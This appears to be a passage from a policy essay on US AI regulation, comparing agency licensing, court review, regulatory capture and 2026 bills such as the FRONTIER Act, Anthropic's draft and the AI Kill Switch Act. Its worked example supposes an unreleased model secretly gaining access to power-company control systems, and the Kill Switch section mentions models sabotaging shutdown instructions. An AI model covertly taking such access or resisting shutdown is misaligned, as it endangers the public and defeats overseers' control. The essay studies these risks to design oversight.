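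Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defend the agencies in *Law and Leviathan* (2020), arguing that American courts already enforce much of Fuller's list against agencies. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, gives three examples: agencies must follow their own rules, agencies must state their reasons beforehand instead of inventing them later, and courts strongly disfavour retroactive rules. The laboratory could win if the agency's regulations promised applicants a chance to fix their containment and officials never offered one. It could also win if the agency's lawyers came up with a better reason for the refusal only after the laboratory sued.

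These protections have gaps. Since 1947, the Supreme Court has let agencies announce a new standard while deciding a particular case, so the laboratory might first learn what counts as adequate containment from the letter refusing its application. Fuller thought his principles did not suit decisions such as how to divide scarce broadcasting licences among rivals. His objection would apply to AI licences if the agency capped the number of large training runs, but not if it licensed everyone who qualified.

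Sunstein and Vermeule concede that judges may lack the time and expertise to review agencies properly, and that the principles sometimes have to give way to other public goals. Meakin (2021), in a review of *Law and Leviathan*, adds that an agency can satisfy every principle and still fail to serve the common good. An agency that followed procedure perfectly could still reject every useful safety experiment proposed to it.

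Other critics think Fuller's list is the wrong test. In *Leviathan’s Apologists* (Law & Liberty), Richard Epstein objects that it leaves out the right to a neutral judge and a full defence. Larkin and Canaparo (2021), in *Gunfight at the New Deal Corral*, argue that agencies judging their own cases are biased, so the law they apply departs from the law as written. This bias is a serious worry if the laboratory's first appeal goes to an agency employee. Congress could reduce it by sending appeals to an independent tribunal.

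### What a court could do about the refusal

The laboratory's best chance is to argue that the agency misread its statute. The Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on such questions in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still learn from the agency's reading, especially where it draws on technical expertise, but they decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress allowed refusals only where a model might escape, and the agency refused because the published results might help others, the laboratory would probably win. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that deference had let agencies change course even when Congress had given them no power to do so, which made it hard for anyone to rely on the law. His reason is close to Fuller's requirement that law be stable.

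Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. If the statute lets the agency define "adequate containment", judges will not replace a reasonable definition with their own.

Judges defer much more to an agency's technical findings. In 2020, for example, two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids applied to the FDA for permission to sell their products, and the FDA refused the next year. The companies complained that the FDA had changed what evidence it required, and that it had called marketing plans important but hadn't read theirs. A federal appeals court sided with them in January 2024. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the appeals court had been wrong to call the refusals arbitrary, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). It sent the case back because the appeals court had also used the wrong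 test to decide whether ignoring the marketing plans was a harmless error.

Tobacco Control Laws' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) shows that the Supreme Court would not consider a study that appeared after the companies had applied, partly because it was not in the agency's record. Similarly, if the AI laboratory ran a convincing containment test after the refusal, it would have to submit the result in a new application. This is sensible because judges are reviewing what officials did with the evidence they had, but it suits a field where the evidence changes slowly.

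A national-security claim would narrow review further. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, an appeals court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it, but the judges did not question the president's view of the danger. The laboratory might likewise get to see the unclassified evidence and still be refused permission to train. Proof of a bad motive can still defeat the government, as Anthropic's retaliation case in California showed.

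Even a victory usually means only that the agency has to decide again, and by then the research may be pointless. The Supreme Court ruled on the e-cigarette refusals about three and a half years after the FDA issued them. If the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months, as Salvador reported, then by the end of that period, matching a model refused at the start would take about a fortieth of the computing. Other laboratories would probably have built something similar. The nonprofit's grant would have run out, and its staff would have left for other jobs.

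A temporary injunction is faster, but it works better against an order to stop than against a refusal, because overcoming a refusal would require a judge to grant permission that no official had given. An injunction also may not last. Hickman and colleagues count 197 preliminary injunctions against the second Trump administration by mid-2025, but the administration had won 20 of the 25 cases the Supreme Court had decided on its emergency docket. Judges can move quickly when a statutory deadline requires it. In January 2025, with a statutory ban on TikTok about to take effect, the Supreme Court ruled one week after hearing the arguments.

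Under a general law, the government bears the delay because it has to go to court to stop a researcher who has already started work. A cautious university may still give up a lawful project if the penalties are large and the law is vague.

### Who controls the officials?

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal so that presidents could not dictate their decisions. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court held that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The six-to-three ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the president fire the heads of most independent regulators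 at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in another case that day.

An AI licensing commission would almost certainly fall under the Supreme Court's new rule, which covers multi-member agencies that exercise executive power, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The job protection that Senator Paul's bill gives a biology board would probably fail for the same reason. Supporters of the ruling can argue that it improves accountability because voters can blame one elected president for what every agency does, but few people will choose a president because an agency refused one training run. A president who dislikes a company can also now replace the commissioners who license it. Published criteria, deadlines and court review therefore matter more than they did before June, because they bind whoever serves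 as commissioner.

### How often do agencies fail?

Regulatory capture means that an agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, so many study officials who later take jobs in industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms they might have joined. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 lawyers at the securities regulator through 284 civil cases, found that those who left for private firms tended to have enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. An AI agency would have to hire from the laboratories and would lose staff to them, so it matters whether the laboratories prefer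 to hire officials who were strict or officials who did them favours.

Capture can also happen when an agency relies on a company to check itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA let Boeing do much of the checking, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. They also describe how Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

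The FDA offers the best evidence on the trade-off between delay and error. In 1992, Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the system and later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimate of years lost is deliberately high, so the faster reviews look like a clear improvement.

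The deadlines had a drawback, however. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so that number is very uncertain, and FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter found a similar pattern in a larger study in 2012. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) found that serious safety problems came to light after approval for 71 (32%) of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Only three left the market, and in most cases the FDA added or publicised a warning. An AI agency with a 60-day deadline would need a similar way to correct its mistakes, but it would not have one for published weights.

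Critics of licensing often cite nuclear power. NuScale, an American company, applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the design and application. But licensing explains only part of the industry's delays and high costs. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years to license and then more than eleven to finish, and they cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied why American reactors became more expensive between 1976 and 1987, and attributed more than half of the increase to indirect costs such as supervising workers, though safety rules may have caused some of those costs too.

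In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to become more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. That December, its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 they first scheduled. Agencies can evidently speed up under pressure. It will take years to find out whether the faster reviews are as good, because nobody has operated the reactors yet.

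### How legislatures and prosecutors fail

Companies can influence both statutes and agencies. In 2013, the New York Times reported that the bank Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on financial derivatives. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and its partners found that over eight years state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied largely from models that companies and advocacy groups had written, and that more than 2,100 became law. Copying is not bad in itself. New York and Illinois, for example, copied much of California's AI law. Statutes have the advantage that opponents can read the text before the vote, but a favour written into law usually lasts until another majority removes it.

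General laws also leave discretion with the people who enforce them. Under SB 53, an Attorney General could sue a company that had criticised them and ignore a friendlier one that had committed the same violation. Davis applied his proposals to prosecutors for this reason, writing that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". American courts sometimes intervene. In the 1880s, San Francisco required permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials refused about 200 Chinese owners and approved all but one of about 80 others, and in 1886 the Supreme Court overturned the resulting convictions for operating without permission. Evidence this clear is rare, and in 1996 the Court held that defendants who allege racial bias must show that prosecutors did not prosecute similar people of another race before they can demand the government's files. There are only a handful of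 frontier developers, so a company might find no similar case to cite.

The most common legislative failure may be doing nothing. Mark and Scher observe that governments have tended to act after a disaster, as when the United States created the FAA in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Legislators can also leave a bad law in place. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new testing. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing an asbestos ban under the Act, and a court struck down most of the ban in 1991. Congress did not substantially revise the Act until 2016, and the agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the country until 2024.

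An AI statute with an outdated compute threshold could survive just as long. The laboratory that was refused permission can at least sue the agency over its decision. People whom an outdated law leaves unprotected can campaign and vote, but no American court will order Congress to write a better law.

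## Can a general law include a power to stop a dangerous model?

A statute can set general duties for every developer and also state in advance when the government may stop one developer's model. The most detailed American attempt is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, officials would license the auditors of the largest companies rather than require anyone to get approval to train or release a model. The Commerce Secretary could temporarily suspend a model that became an imminent danger.

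### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sorts developers by size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
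| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a statement; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessment |

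The company in the earlier example earns $2 billion a year. If its revenue had been steady, it would have earned $6 billion over three years, so it would reach the top tier once it had also spent $10 billion on AI.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would fill in the details through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this power narrow, and it does cover only a few subjects, chiefly minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and the size thresholds. But the minimum requirements could be demanding, and they would close a gap in California's law, which lets a company comply by following a weak framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write these requirements, which is hardly realistic because White House review and public comment alone can take longer.

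The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds, for example to exempt ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but only Congress could lower them. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside the whole bill, including the emergency power. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations in its June policy framework and suggested that one based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

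### Licensing the auditors

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. IVOs, rather than the government, would make most of the judgements about models. Applicants for a licence would submit a plan describing their tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

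An IVO would report to the department and the company simultaneously, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. The bill does not itself require the company to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

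The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Companies would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its licence. The emergency power has no such delay, so the Secretary might at first have to use it without a licensed auditor's evidence.

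### The emergency order

Under section 8, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill keeps the state laws' thresholds for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage). It defines "imminent" as "present or impending". An order can cover the whole model or only certain users and uses.

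The Secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for them. The order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not simply issue another on the same facts.

To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger passes.

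A company would have ten days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer, and the company would see all the information behind the order. The Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard.

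Once the order was final, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The burden would shift to the company, because the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The court would have ten days to set a timetable, and the order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it. Before a final order, courts could hear only claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's position or authority under the Act, violated the Constitution. A company that believed the Secretary was punishing it for criticism, as Anthropic successfully argued in its California case, might have to wait for a final order before suing.

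Congress would get a copy of each order within three days and a report twice a year on how the power had been used. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other action taken substantially on that ground. This would make it harder, but not impossible, to repeat the export order of June 2026. Officials could say they were keeping technology from a foreign military, and a judge would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

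### Three other designs

Anthropic's draft bill became public on 16 October, when Politico obtained it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the district court in Washington to suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

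Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

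The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have to match the order to the danger, perhaps by disabling one capability before shutting down the whole system.

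The first row of the table is based on the bill's text, and the other three are based on press reports and commentary. A dash marks a point that the reports and commentary don't settle.

| | Who decides? | On what finding? | Who bears the burden? | For how long? | What review? | Is research reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary at the hearing, company in court | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing in the department, then federal court | Yes, including development and internal use |
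| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Commerce Department | – | A judge rules before any suspension | Yes, including development and internal use |
| Senate draft | The government, with the extent of its power undecided | Model is unsafe | – | – | Challenge in federal court | Reports mention only release |
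| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A "covered incident" has happened | Secretary must first determine that it happened | – | – | Mostly not: it leaves out structured tests, academic use and systems not offered to outsiders |

### One warning under two bills

Suppose the company in the earlier example is using an unreleased model to run experiments on its own computers. Its auditor discovers that the model has secretly gained access to the control systems of several power companies, and concludes that the model could at any time cause a blackout costing billions of dollars.

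The timetable below assumes that everyone uses the full time allowed, except that the Secretary acts on the day the warning arrives. Because reports of Anthropic's draft give no deadlines for the department or the judge, the right-hand column assumes that officials need two days to prepare their case and that the ordinary federal rules on temporary restraining orders apply. Under those rules, a judge can issue an order within hours without hearing the other side, but it lasts at most 14 days and can normally be extended only once.

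| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor reaches its conclusion | The auditor reaches its conclusion |
| 3 | The auditor tells the Secretary, who issues a provisional order without notice; the company must stop using the model | The auditor tells the department; the company may keep using the model |
| 5 | The model remains suspended | The department asks for a temporary order, and the judge grants or refuses it |
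| 6 | Congress receives the provisional order | The model is suspended if the judge agreed |
| 13 | The company requests a hearing | The temporary order continues |
| 19 | The company prepares for the hearing | The temporary order expires unless the judge extends it |
| 33 | The department is still considering the case | The extension expires; a longer suspension requires an injunction, after a hearing for both sides |
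| 43 | The Secretary decides after the hearing | Any injunction continues on the judge's terms |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses, or the Secretary replaces it with a final one and the company sues | Any injunction continues on the judge's terms |
| 58 | The court sets a timetable for the lawsuit | Any injunction continues on the judge's terms |
| 138 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Any injunction continues on the judge's terms |

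If the auditor is right, a disaster could happen in the two days between the warning and the judge's ruling. The company might stop voluntarily, but a law like this is meant for companies that won't. Even under the House bill, the Secretary might not hear of the danger for three days, although the auditor must report it as soon as practicable.

If the auditor is wrong, Anthropic's draft protects the company much better. A judge might refuse the order on day 5, whereas under the House bill the company could lose its model for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. The company could shorten this by asking for a hearing on day 3, which would move the Secretary's deadline up to day 33 and the end of the provisional order to day 40. But if the Secretary then let the order lapse, no court would ever review the evidence. The export controls on Anthropic also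 ended without a court reviewing the evidence, though under the House bill the company would at least have received reasons.

### How bad must the danger be?

Critics think the threshold for stopping a model is too high. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the Hugging Face attack would not have met it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replies that the company took its threshold from California law, and that developers would remain liable for smaller harms. He also accepts that it is probably time to reconsider the threshold.

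The House bill's threshold may be lower than it looks, because read literally it requires a present risk of disaster, not that the disaster be close. The Secretary could argue that agents able to break into one company already presented a material risk of a billion-dollar attack on others. This reading would make the power more useful in an emergency, but it would also let a Secretary restrict almost any model with strong hacking abilities. A court could insist on a narrower reading, but only after the provisional order had ended.

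The Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds, including ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Officials could also act when a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, even if nobody was harmed. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced.

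The FRONTIER Act's definition of "acceptable" creates a different problem, because it lets a company skip precautions that are worth their cost. A company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $4 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the company's precautions are acceptable. This is true even if the company skips a $0.5 billion precaution that would halve the risk and so avoid $1 billion of expected harm, which Shavell's analysis would require it to take.

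The result also depends on numbers that nobody knows, so an auditor who expected a model to cure diseases could accept a risk that another auditor would reject. The Under Secretary could reduce auditors' discretion by publishing minimum methods for assessments, though any flexible standard leaves some discretion. A better definition would also require every precaution whose benefits outweighed its burdens.

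### Officials or a judge?

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since one department cut off its models in June and another unlawfully retaliated against it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but accepts that someone who distrusts the executive might sensibly limit its power to shut models down (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly objects to the Kill Switch Act because he expects officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an attack with it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Reason, 2026).

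A judge can act quickly, because courts can issue temporary orders within hours. A judge may also be as well informed as a Commerce Secretary, because both would depend on the auditor and on experts. The department's burden of proof is a bigger difficulty. According to Nathan Calvin, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, the draft would make officials show, without any deference from the judge, that no alternative could prevent the disaster. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer. If Calvin's reading is right, officials could lose because they did not yet understand the model.

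Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, a department that expected to lose in court could send another export letter instead, and the company would lose much of the protection it wanted from the judge. The House bill's exclusivity clause is stronger on this point.

How much two days matter depends on the danger. With the invented numbers from earlier, stopping a model costs $0.3 billion and the disaster would cost $100 billion, so acting before a judge rules is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing the disaster. That supports letting officials act first, but it does not justify a 45-day wait for a court. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

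Neither bill deals well with a Secretary who refuses to act. Under the House bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so an official close to a company could ignore an auditor's warning without having to tell Congress. State attorneys general could still sue under general laws, as California did over the Hugging Face attack. Calvin fears that Anthropic's draft would stop states from suspending dangerous models, which would leave nobody to act if the department did not.

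### Who pays the auditors and writes the rules?

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid reporting problems. Bullock warns that, without government licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's draft requires only registration, and Cimino says the company is still considering how to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

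The House bill's licensing system is a partial remedy. An IVO could lose its licence for approving a dangerous model, and the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time to check the IVO's findings. But the very large developers would still choose their own IVOs, and because there would be only about five of these developers, an IVO that offended one could lose a fifth of its market. The Under Secretary could address this through the conflict-of-interest rules, or Congress could have officials assign the auditors. The auditors who check large developers' compliance each year would not need a licence.

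Anthropic wrote one of these drafts and seems to have influenced another. The Senate negotiators were close to an agreement until Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. In a September letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation told senators that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). The House bill partly meets that demand by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock says Anthropic's draft contains almost no such rulemaking.

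A company's authorship is a reason to read a draft closely, but doesn't prove the draft is bad. Developers know which duties are practical, and Bullock gives Anthropic credit for proposing more than other frontier laboratories had. The draft's limits on officials would also protect Anthropic's competitors. Its weak controls on auditors are harder to defend, because they benefit developers without protecting anyone from abuse by the government.

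### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but no vote appears to have followed.

Trahan has since started to rewrite the bill, including its override of state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later, Trahan had still not published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Trahan may proceed without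 Obernolte.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year. The Senate negotiators do not appear to have introduced their bill. Cruz now hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Anthropic's draft has no official status unless a member of Congress introduces it. The company has promised to revise the draft's section on state laws.

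This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, an override will need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

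AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found that, as of 4 December, the parties had no clear consensus on the core ideas of such a bill, and lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones.
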